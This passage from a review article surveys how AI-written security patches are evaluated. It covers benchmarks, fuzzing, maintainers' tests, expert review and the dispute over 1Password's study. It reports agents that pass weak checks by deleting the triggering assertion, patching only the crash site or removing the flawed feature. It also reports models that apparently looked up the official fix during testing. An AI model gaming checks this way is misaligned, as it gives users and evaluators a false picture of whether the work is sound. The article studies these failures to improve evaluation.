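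By September 2026, the strongest agents passed this kind of check nearly every time. On PatchBench, Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked the original exploit in 97.2% of tasks. PatchBench and SEC-bench use different tasks, so the difference from the 34.0% on SEC-bench isn't an exact measure of progress. OpenHands, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked the original exploit in only 57.7% of PatchBench tasks.

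A score of 97.2% does not show how many of the patches block only the supplied input, as patch C does, or how many damage the program, as B and E do. When Shen and colleagues also applied stricter tests of security and intended behaviour, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks. OpenHands with the older GPT-5 solved 42.3%, although it had blocked 96.2% of the exploits, only one percentage point fewer than Codex.

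## Testing a patch with maintainers' tests and new attack inputs

Besides checking a patch against the known exploit and the older tests, evaluators can run the tests that maintainers added with their own fix, or generate new inputs and watch how the patched program handles them. Both methods catch many bad patches that pass the basic checks, but a good patch can fail a badly designed test.

### Two patches for one PHP bug

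Le and colleagues use a bug in PHP's `range()` function to show what maintainers' tests add. The function lists the values between two limits, so `range(1, 4)` returns the numbers 1 to 4 and `range('a', 'd')` returns the letters a to d. If one limit is a number and the other is a string such as `'0'`, PHP should convert the string to a number and return numbers.

Inside PHP, each type of value has a type number: 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. When either limit had a type number of 6 or more, the buggy code added the two type numbers together. A sum below 12 meant that one limit was not a string, so the code treated both as numbers. But the call `range(9.9, [])`, with a floating-point number and an empty array, gives 5 + 7 = 12, the same sum as two strings. PHP therefore treated both values as strings and crashed.

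The maintainers replaced the sum with a separate check of each type. An automated repair tool instead added a check, just before PHP reads the strings, that raises an error if either limit isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

The maintainers also added a test that calls `range(9.9, '0')` and requires ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) reproduce the test in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*.

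| Version of PHP | `range(9.9, [])` | `range(9.9, '0')` |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | crash | crash |
| Maintainers' fix | no crash | ten numbers |
| Repair tool's patch | no crash | error |

(The test's title records that `range(9.9, '0')` had crashed too, so PHP must have given the one-digit string a type number of 7 here instead of the usual 6.)

The repair tool's patch is safe, but it rejects a call that PHP's specification allows. The exploit and the older tests could not reveal this because none of them made such a call and checked its result.

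### Three Claude models on 112 bugs

Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs (62 in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++) from 84 projects. They took the maintainers' tests from each official fix and hid them from the agent. The harness replays each exploit ten times because some bugs cause a crash only occasionally. After the usual checks, it adds the maintainers' tests and runs the suite again.

Three Claude models attempted all 112 bugs with the same agent software:

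| Model | Exploit blocked | Regression tests passed | Maintainers' tests passed | Blocked the exploit but failed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that blocked the exploit failed the maintainers' tests. The gap between the two results was widest in C and C++, where Sonnet 4.0's patches blocked the exploit for 23 of the 25 bugs but passed the maintainers' tests for only nine. The models' results on the regression tests were nearly the same.

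From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, scores on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points and scores on blocking the exploit rose by 12.5, yet Le and colleagues say that the maintainers' test scores rose much more slowly. Their claim does hold for the proportional drop in failures. Opus 4.7 failed to block 11 exploits, less than half of Sonnet 4.0's 25, but it failed the maintainers' tests 44 times, more than two-thirds of Sonnet 4.0's 63. Each model ran only once, so differences of a few points may be chance.

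The exploit check was also nearly redundant when the maintainers' tests were run. Among 734 results from all the controlled experiments, only one patch passed those tests while the exploit still worked.

### PVBench

Yu and colleagues ran a larger comparison using their benchmark PVBench, which has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, the standard Python interpreter and the compiler toolkit LLVM. They left out fixes that added a feature, because the maintainers' test might then check for behavior the unpatched program never had.

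The maintainers' tests take three forms. Some, like the PHP test, compare the program's output with a stored copy. Others call a library's functions one by one and check what each returns. In a test for the data-storage library HDF5, the call that used to crash must return a failure code. For interpreters, the test is often a script with its own checks. One Python test checks that `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` raises a `TypeError`.

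Yu and colleagues ran each of three repair systems with two models and gave every combination five attempts per vulnerability, for a total of 6,270 attempts. The "basic checks" below are the exploit and the project's existing tests.

| System | Model | Passed basic checks | Also passed maintainers' tests | Share of passing patches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 523 | 40.1% |
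| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 465 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 217 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 205 | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 205 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 87 | 41.3% |
| All | | 2,952 | 1,702 | 42.3% |

Both models are from 2025, so their success rates are out of date. The share of patches lost may have changed less, since Opus 4.7 still lost 33% of its patches on Le and colleagues' bugs.

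Yu and colleagues then read the 1,250 patches that failed only the maintainers' tests. In 54% of them, the change was in the right place but broke the program's specified behaviour, as in the PHP case. Another 41% changed a different function from the one the maintainers changed. The remaining 4% used poor coding practice. One of these, in LLVM, checked for an overflow by adding two numbers and testing whether the sum was larger than the starting value. C++ compilers may assume that such additions never overflow, so they could remove the check.

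They also compared the official fixes with the 1,702 patches that passed everything. They judged 74% of these patches equivalent and another 16% correct but slower or less clear. The other 10% (172 patches) were wrong. Some deleted the assertion that the exploit triggered (an assertion is a line that stops the program when something impossible seems to have happened). Others reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that the faulty access no longer went out of bounds.

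Results depended heavily on the vulnerability. For 65 of the 209 vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic checks also passed the maintainers' tests, while for 59, every such patch failed them. Yu and colleagues infer that some vulnerabilities are inherently harder to repair, but a test that accepts only one fix would produce the same pattern.

### Strict tests that reject good patches

Tests can be too strict because developers often build the program with their own fix, run the exploit input and store the output as the expected result. This output contains incidental details as well as required behaviour. One PVBench test, for the XML library libxml2, includes the exact wording of an error message about a circular definition, so an equally safe patch that rejected the same file with a differently worded message would fail. The PHP test is fairer because PHP's specification requires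 the result it checks.

Yu and colleagues assigned all 1,250 rejected patches to error categories, so they reported no false rejections. But they used the "incorrect root cause" category whenever a patch changed a different function from the official fix. A flaw can sometimes be repaired correctly in more than one place, so changing a different function doesn't show that a patch was wrong.

The tests in two benchmarks later proved too strict. Wei and colleagues had adapted some of PATCHEVAL's exploit tests from the projects' regression tests, so those exploit tests were tied too closely to one way of fixing the flaw. *PatchEval-Verified* (2026), released in July, contains revised tests for all 230 vulnerabilities. In its results, OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the most vulnerabilities, 193 (83.9%).

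The best system in the original study repaired only 53, but much of that difference must come from newer models and agents. The revision also made some exploits so strong that even the official fix may fail. To measure the effect of the looser tests alone, someone would have to grade the same patches under both versions.

*ExploreRepair* (2026), a study of repair agents, started with 176 PATCHEVAL vulnerabilities that had both an exploit test and unit tests. It dropped seven because the benchmark's tests did not compile with the vulnerable code. This can happen when a test calls a function that exists only in the official fix. A correct patch without that function would then fail. *ExploreRepair* also dropped vulnerabilities from another collection whose exploit test passed before any repair.

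The second benchmark is CVE-Bench, the set of 20 Python vulnerabilities from Gatti (2026), *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. Gatti had planned to use the maintainers' tests but found that many fixes had none, so Claude Sonnet wrote the tests from the security advisory, the vulnerable code and the official fix. Gatti kept a test only if it failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

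Five of these tests rejected valid fixes. After Gatti corrected them, each model's score rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of its 60 attempts. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between OpenAI's and Poolside's models became statistically significant. Gatti's procedure for accepting tests could not have caught the problem, because the official fix will normally pass a test written from it. Detecting an overly strict test requires trying a correct fix written another way.

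A harness error can make a good patch fail even when the test is sound. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework written in Go, and extended one of its tests. The maintainers had edited the same test, so the harness could not insert their version and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The harness now restores the original test files before it adds the maintainers' tests.

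### A crash far from its cause

Generated inputs can test a patch even when the maintainers wrote no tests. Shen and colleagues illustrate why such inputs are needed with CVE-2022-1276, the flaw in the Ruby implementation mruby mentioned in the first section.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler first translates the program into simple instructions called bytecode, and a virtual machine then carries them out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each argument in its own slot. With 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single slot. The virtual machine looks at the number of arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

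In one kind of assignment, two extra values also count as arguments, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array at 13 ordinary arguments, but it started at 14. With exactly 13, the total was 15, but the compiler had not packed anything. The virtual machine expected an array, so it treated an ordinary value as the array's address and read memory out of bounds. The sanitizer reported the crash in the virtual machine, although the mistake was in the compiler.

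The maintainers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead patched the virtual machine, adding a check at the point of the crash that the slot really holds an array. This blocks the known exploit but leaves two problems:

- Other parts of the virtual machine read arguments in the same way and have no such check. A similar assignment to part of a Ruby array still causes an out-of-bounds read.
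- If the first argument happens to be an array, the new check passes. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the program continues with the wrong arguments.

A different crashing input would expose the unguarded code. The wrong arguments don't cause a crash, so an evaluator would find them only by comparing the program's output with the correct output.

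Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the maintainers' fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed a listed function in 64% of its patches for those tasks.

### How PatchBench generates and sorts its inputs

In response, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, which has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They selected only flaws whose official fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, so that a memorised fix would not fit.

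Every reference patch was also checked by hand, because the official record can be wrong. One commit listed as the fix for an overflow in the graphics library Skia had only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the old exploit stopped working but the flaw remained. Shen and colleagues discarded tasks like this one and removed unrelated changes from the other reference patches.

They test each patch as follows:

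1. Run a directed fuzzer on the vulnerable program for ten minutes. It starts from the known exploit, follows the same path through the code up to some decision point and then branches off, which produces many inputs similar to the exploit.
2. Run the project's usual fuzzer for another ten minutes to reach other parts of the program.
3. Try every input on the vulnerable program and on the reference-patched one. Inputs that cause the sanitizer error only in the vulnerable program go into a crashing set. Inputs that cause no error in either go into a benign set.
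4. Run the crashing set on the agent's version. The patch fails if the sanitizer reports any error.
5. Run the benign set on the agent's version. The sanitizer must stay silent, and the final output, such as decoded values or generated files, must match that of the reference-patched program.
6. Run the project's unit tests. The agent's version must pass every test that the reference-patched program passes.

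Directed fuzzing found most of the new attacks, with a median of 33 crashing inputs per vulnerability compared with four from the usual fuzzer. Shen and colleagues run the program with the reference patch three times on each benign input and discard any input whose output changes, so that patches aren't penalised for random variation.

The invented function from the first section shows how the sorting works. With patch D as the reference, four message lengths would give these results:

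| Length | Unpatched | Reference (D) | Set | Patch C | Patch E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | delivered | delivered | benign | delivered | delivered |
| 64 | delivered | delivered | benign | delivered | dropped |
| 299 | sanitizer error | dropped | crashing | sanitizer error | dropped |
| 300 | sanitizer error | dropped | crashing | dropped | dropped |

Patch C fails because of the 299-byte message and patch E because of the 64-byte one.

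The procedure requires only that the sanitizer report no error on the crashing set, so the patched program may either reject each input or process it. This is reasonable when the input is malformed, but some crashing inputs are legitimate. The call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed unpatched PHP, so it would go into the crashing set, and the repair tool's patch would pass by raising an error. Only a unit test that required the ten numbers the call should return would catch the mistake, so maintainers' tests are still needed alongside generated inputs.

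### Results for 11 agents

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, eight of which are shown in the table. They gave each agent the known exploit. The budget was $5 per task, except for Atlantis, which had four times as much. Atlantis and RoboDuck were built for the AI Cyber Challenge.

| Agent | Known exploit blocked | Whole crashing set passed | Behaviour checks passed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
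| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
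| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

"Behaviour checks" are steps 5 and 6, and "solved" means that the patch passed everything. On average across the 11 agents, 83.1% of patches blocked the known exploit, but only 45.3% of tasks were solved. Checking only the known exploit therefore made the scores 1.83 times as high. The inflation is probably smaller for ordinary vulnerabilities, because PatchBench contains only flaws for which patching the crash site is likely to fail.

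Ranking the models by exploits blocked also gave the wrong order. With the same agent software, GPT-5 blocked far more exploits than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

The two weakest agents in the table did better on behaviour than on security. This is weak evidence of skill, since a program that an agent has barely changed will usually still behave normally on benign inputs.

Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task made little difference. With the larger budget, Codex solved 61.5% of the tasks, and all 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

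Codex wrote 81 patches that blocked the known exploit but failed another test. In 41 of them, the check it added near the crash was too narrow and left other routes to the same flaw. In a task from the chemistry library RDKit, for example, it enlarged one list just before the overflow, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different lists. Some agents removed the feature that contained the flaw. Buttercup, another competition system, stopped an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Checks that were too broad, like the one in patch E, were less common.

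### Comparing outputs or internal states

PatchBench's most unusual check is its output comparison. Without it, the share of tasks counted as solved would rise by 8.1 percentage points on average. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and concluded that every one was a bad repair, although this is a small sample from one agent.

AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark, checks whether a program's variables have the same values with the model's patch as with the official one. Its script finds a function from which the program reaches both patches' changes, then uses a debugger to record the values of that function's variables after the patched code has run.

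This can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the output, but Shen and colleagues point out that it may also reject good patches. Two correct programs can work differently inside. One might count the bytes it has copied and the other the bytes still to copy, and both would produce the same result.

Meta tested the comparison of internal states on 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had already passed ten minutes of fuzzing. Security experts compared these patches with the official fixes and accepted only five. The method passed all five, along with seven of the 39 that the experts had rejected. With so few good patches, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 45%. On some tasks, the exploit never reached the code that the debugger was monitoring, so there was nothing to compare.

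### What fuzzing cannot reach

The 39 rejected patches show that surviving fuzzing can be weak evidence that a patch is correct. Some may have prevented every crash but damaged the program's normal behaviour, which a fuzzer that only looks for crashes won't detect. Meta also used only the original fuzzer, without the directed stage that found most of PatchBench's new attacks.

Directed fuzzing also misses some incomplete patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed all of PatchBench's checks and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's had left part of the root cause in place. No generated input had reached the affected code.

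Some code is hard to reach by generating inputs. If a section runs only when four bytes match a particular value, a random guess has about one chance in four billion of reaching it. Shen and colleagues suggest adding symbolic execution, a technique that works out from the code what an input must contain to follow a given path.

Longer fuzzing also won't catch a flaw that the sanitizer can't recognise, such as OpenSSL's acceptance of nonces that were too long. Fuzzing needs a harness that feeds inputs into the program, and PatchBench left out vulnerabilities that had no working fuzzer.

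### Using an AI agent as the attacker

Iranmanesh and colleagues use an AI agent to find new attacks, so they can test patches for flaws that cause no crash. One agent writes an exploit and another patches the program. The attacking agent then looks for a different exploit of the same flaw in the patched version. If the new exploit works when the system runs it, the patching agent must block it too. This continues for up to four rounds.

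The experiment covered 101 vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found a way past a patch that had already blocked the first exploit, and it found 68 new exploits in total. Some may be variations on the same attack, because the system rejects only exact repeats. In four runs, the attacker was still succeeding in the final round, so further attacks might have defeated those patches.

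The official fix can be incomplete too. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside that folder. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. But if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` begins with the same characters, so the library could still write files to the neighbouring folder. The maintainers fixed this in 2025 by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

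A test that treats the 2016 fix as correct can't detect this gap, which is why checking reference patches by hand matters. Maintainers' tests normally pass on the maintainers' own fix, and PatchBench's crashing set includes only inputs that the reference patch handles safely.

Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore wrote two sets of attacks that neither agent saw and used them to grade the final patches. One set has 324 attacks that the official fixes stop. The other has 66 attacks that still work after the official fixes, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities. Maintainers later closed 14 of the gaps that these 66 attacks exploit, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

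| Method | Attacks that the official fix stops | Attacks that the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a patch, no attacker | 78.1% blocked | 42.1% blocked |
| Repeated attack and repair | 84.7% blocked | 62.5% blocked |

These figures are averages across vulnerabilities, counting a run that produced no acceptable patch as zero. Repeated attack and repair cost more, about $2.09 per vulnerability versus $0.45. Its patches blocked many attacks that the official fixes had missed, but also let through some that the official fixes stopped.

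## Judging patches by reading them

Someone reading a patch can notice faults that no test input has triggered. For example, anyone reading patch C for the invented function can see that it rejects only one length. The fault in patch E, which rejects lengths of 64 and above, is harder to spot because the reader has to know that the protocol allows a message of exactly 64 bytes. The results of expert review therefore depend on how well the reviewers know the program and on the standard they apply.

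### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven autonomous systems worked on open-source C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) analyses the results and adds a test of two simpler agents on the same vulnerabilities. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The other, MultiRetrieval, does little more than search the code and write patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a working exploit and the crash report.

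The researchers built each patched program, replayed the exploit and ran the functional tests. Experts then read the patches that had passed. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 vulnerabilities, but the experts judged 20 of them wrong (37.7%). They judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches wrong (45.6%). Reading the patches took about a person-week for each agent, while the model cost only $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

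The competition systems varied more. About 16% of the patches from Atlantis, the winner, and about 21% of those from Buttercup were wrong. A third system submitted no wrong patches, perhaps because it fuzzed each patch for five minutes first, or because it happened to patch easier flaws. For two others, more than two thirds of submissions were wrong, mostly because they submitted many bad patches for one or two flaws. The 16% to 38% range quoted from this work covers Atlantis, Buttercup and Claude Code but leaves out the systems that did worse.

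Some of the wrong patches changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover. One produced the wrong colours at the edges of an image because it mishandled neighbouring pixels during a colour conversion. Another turned relative links into absolute paths while unpacking an archive, when it should only have checked where the links led. For endless loops, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty condition unchanged.

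Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test with newer agents. The team, which built Atlantis, ran ten combinations of agent software and model, all current in February 2026, on the same 63 vulnerabilities. Each agent had up to three attempts per vulnerability and saw the error output after a failure. The team then read all 630 patches. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. Among patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% were wrong for the best combinations and about 40% for the weakest. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

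In all, 145 patches passed the checks and were still wrong. The team sorted them by fault, putting some patches in more than one group:

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | Adds a needed check, but also returns early and skips later processing |
| Treats the symptom | 38 | Enlarges a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculated size |
| Guard too weak or incomplete | 28 | Limits a memory request, but still allows huge ones |
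| Wrong function or data type | 15 | Relies on a packet length that the attacker supplies |
| Wrong security strategy | 15 | Restricts a dangerous remote lookup that should be switched off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Reasonable but imperfect |

The patches in the largest group fix the flaw but break the program's normal behavior, so a stronger exploit test would not have caught them.

### Kumushi and its two-tier metric

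In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) made expert review the second stage of scoring when they tested their own repair agent, Kumushi. Kumushi spends up to 12 hours fuzzing from the known exploit to find other inputs that crash the program. It records which functions run before each crash, ranks them by how likely they are to contain the flaw, and gives the top 20 to the model.

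The test set has 178 vulnerabilities from 30 C and C++ projects. In the first tier, a patch must compile, stop the exploit and pass the project's tests. Wang and colleagues call it "plausible" only if it also survives every crashing input found in 12 hours of fuzzing. Patches that fail only the fuzzing check count as "partial".

In the second tier, people read the plausible patches. Wang and colleagues recruited eight graduate students with at least a year of experience in vulnerability research. For each bug, three of them ran the exploit, worked out the root cause and labelled each patch a "root-cause fix" or a "symptom fix". They did not see one another's answers or know which tool had written the patch, and the majority label became the final one. The raters also flagged unrelated edits. They could consult the developers' fix but did not have to treat it as correct.

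The raters then compared the patches from Kumushi and Codex under these rules:

1. A root-cause fix beats a symptom fix.
2. If both patches repair the root cause, the one that targets the faulty logic more precisely wins. Fewer unrelated edits break a remaining tie.
3. If neither does, the patch that covers more of the affected code paths and edge cases wins.

Both agents ran GPT-5.2, and reading the patches reversed their order:

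| Agent | Plausible patches | Root-cause fixes among them | Root-cause fixes as a share of all 178 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 153 (86.0%) | 119 (77.8%) | 66.9% |
| Kumushi | 152 (85.4%) | 129 (84.9%) | 72.5% |

The difference in root-cause fixes is not statistically significant, but the difference in the direct comparison is. On the 144 bugs where both agents had a plausible patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called 37 pairs equal (*p* = 0.0065). This preference only partly reflects correctness. The first rule can decide a pair only if exactly one of the two patches is a symptom fix, and the raters found 57 symptom fixes in all, so at least 50 of the 107 decided pairs must have been decided by precision, unrelated edits or coverage. The evidence that raters prefer Kumushi's patches is therefore stronger than the evidence that those patches are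 more often correct.

Kumushi's approach to finding the flaw may not explain its whole lead either. Its prompt included guidelines on what makes a good fix, and Codex's did not. Kumushi also cost more, an average of $4.02 per bug compared with $0.86 for Codex.

Reading patches is slow. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes per patch. At that rate, reading 305 patches three times each would take about 244 hours. Their first tier uses automated checks to reject some patches so that reviewers don't have to read them.

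Across studies, experts mostly find fewer bad patches when the automatic checks before them are stricter:

| Study | Checks that the patches had passed | Judged wrong by readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge study, Claude Code | Exploit and functional tests | 38% |
| Team Atlanta, ten combinations | Exploit and functional tests | 20–40% |
| Wang and colleagues, Codex | The same, plus 12 hours of fuzzing | 22% |
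| Wang and colleagues, Kumushi | The same, plus 12 hours of fuzzing | 15% |
| Yu and colleagues, six combinations | Exploit, existing tests and maintainers' tests | 10% |
| Shen and colleagues, Codex | Generated inputs, output comparison and unit tests | 7% |

The bugs, models and standards differ between studies, so the order is only suggestive. For example, Wang and colleagues' percentages count symptom fixes, while Team Atlanta's also include patches that damage other behaviour. A weak model can reverse the pattern. In Meta's test of Llama 4 Maverick, experts rejected 39 of 44 patches that had passed fuzzing.

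### The 1Password study

The most disputed figures come from Off-by-1 Labs, the research unit of the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (August 2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, and the AI tools Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

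All six flaws were severe, and each official fix made substantial changes across several files, functions or code paths. The flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. In the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet explains that the team wanted flaws too new for the models to have seen the fixes in training.

Each model tried to patch each flaw under three conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, and free exploration. The team combined these with nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information, and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 2 × 6 × 3 × 9 × 20 = 6,480 patches. The released dataset holds all 6,480, but the published results describe 6,080 because the team excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

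In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the model that had written each patch scored it, starting afresh, and the other model scored it too. The team averaged the two scores. By these scores, 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour, and 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed something else. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. Results varied considerably between the six flaws.

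Mierczuk and colleagues argue that, at such rates, highly automated repair is not worth the effort for complex flaws. Wheeler quotes their observation that a reviewer who understands the code well enough to approve a patch often understands it well enough to write one. If most patches are bad, reviewers may spend more time rejecting them than they would have spent writing their own.

### Disagreements about what counts as success

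The security company Trail of Bits published a critical review of the study on 15 September 2026. Wheeler reports its main count as 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocking the supplied exploit, excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix. Trail of Bits itself calls this a far too generous upper bound.

The 86% and the 26.0% therefore don't contradict each other. They belong to a series of stricter and stricter definitions:

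| Definition of success | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| The supplied exploit fails (Trail of Bits' 3,067 patches) | 86% |
| The flaw is gone and the patch adds no new one | 46.1% |
| The program's other behaviour is also unharmed | 26.0% |
| The fix is also robust | 17% |

The last figure comes from 1Password's research page. It matches what is left of the 26.0% after removing about a third as "fragile". A fragile patch blocks the route to a dangerous operation but leaves the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, an unsafe component evaluates expressions that can contain a user's input. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input so that they would be read as ordinary text. A sound repair would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

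The definition behind the 26.0% figure is the closest of these to the two conditions for a correct repair. The one behind the 17% figure is stricter than those conditions. Escaping that stops every attack is a correct repair, even if a later change to the program could make it fail.

The parties also disagree about how widely the result applies. The paper states that it tested only complex flaws, but Wheeler notes that news summaries often left this out. 1Password also omits it on its research page, where it says that 54% of "AI-generated patches" fail. The company has since revised the paper. Yamashita (2026), on the Japanese news site ITmedia, cites the new edition, whose title refers to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities".

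### Disagreements about the experiment

Other objections apply however success is defined. Trail of Bits found that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix and some barred it from testing. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, not the highest available.

1Password replies that it wanted to model the constraints developers plausibly work under, including default settings, limited budgets and mistaken bug reports. It also publishes separate results, in which the share of clean fixes rose to 31% with only correct information and fell to 15% with wrong information about the cause or the fix. Yamashita reports 24.7% for prompts with no advice on the fix and 7.4% for prompts with plausible but wrong advice. On these figures, the misleading prompts lowered the overall result by only about five percentage points.

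*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post by Davi Ottenheimer on the flyingpenguin blog, quotes the paper's fix rate as 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The second figure matches 1Password's summary, but the summary gives 31% for the first, so the 65.0% and 31% figures probably cover different prompts or count different outcomes. A 65% success rate for well-informed models would support a much more favourable conclusion than 31%.

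Nobody has measured how much the ban on testing and the default settings reduced the models' performance. The effect could be large, since on PATCHEVAL Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired more than twice as many vulnerabilities when it could see failed tests and try again. 1Password concedes that its constraints may have limited the agents and proposes to study stronger verification next.

Ottenheimer points to the paper's own finding that the automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders' answer key for the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, was also faulty. It included only the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one error that they corrected in the next commit. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those.

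If the other 224 patches counted as adding a vulnerability, the share that add one would rise from 4.5% to about 8%. The graders made a similar mistake with Chrome, passing many patches as clean fixes when they had only moved the flaw into another function. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw this way.

Both errors made the models look better than they were. Ottenheimer's evidence about the grading is a good reason to distrust the 26.0%, but no reason to think the true rate was higher. Ottenheimer also accuses 1Password of deliberate disinformation, arguing that the researchers knew of these problems and still led with the uncorrected figures. The paper discloses the problems, though well after the abstract.

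Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the FLAWED paper's scholarship. The FLAWED paper claims there is very little prior work but doesn't cite Meta's AutoPatchBench, and it uses the term "peer review" for comments from three industry colleagues. Hussain also lists arithmetic errors and an incorrect diagram. These faults are reasons to check the paper carefully, but they don't establish a different success rate.

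Hussain notes that all three of the 1Password paper's authors had come to the company from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and the paper uses two patches from that project as a case study. 1Password has released the patches and its software, so outsiders can settle much of the dispute by grading the patches again.

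The 26.0% figure is best read as a rough result for two models on six hard flaws, sometimes under deliberately bad conditions. Correcting the known grading errors would lower it, but the models would probably have scored higher under better conditions.

### Language models as reviewers of patches

Wei and colleagues found in PATCHEVAL that a language model judged patches unreliably, and the 1Password grades are newer evidence of this. LLM judges did much better on explanations, agreeing with human graders about 95% of the time in Sun and Meng's study. Judging explanations is easier because the judge only has to compare a stated cause with a documented one, whereas a judge of patches has to notice faults in new code, including ones that no reference mentions.

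The 65.9% may overstate the difficulty somewhat. The study sent patches to human reviewers when the two models disagreed. If many of the reviewed patches came from that group, agreement on the rest was probably higher. The faulty key also explains some of the misses on Copy Fail, because a patch that copied the maintainers' mistake looked correct when compared with it. A human reviewer who trusted the same key could have made the same error. The researchers found the 248 bad patches without using the graders, by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected fix.

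Models have been more useful for choosing between patches. Team Atlanta collected patches for the same flaw from several agents, kept those that passed the automatic checks, and asked GPT-5.3 Codex to pick the one most likely to be correct. The team already knew from its manual review which patches were correct. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the selected patches were correct more often than any single agent's for almost every number of agents tried, and otherwise tied with the best agent's. Using more than three agents did not reliably help.

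Team Atlanta suggests that comparing candidate patches is informative, since a direct repair stands out beside one that adds redundant checks. But the best candidate may still be wrong, because all three agents may have patched the symptom rather than the underlying bug.

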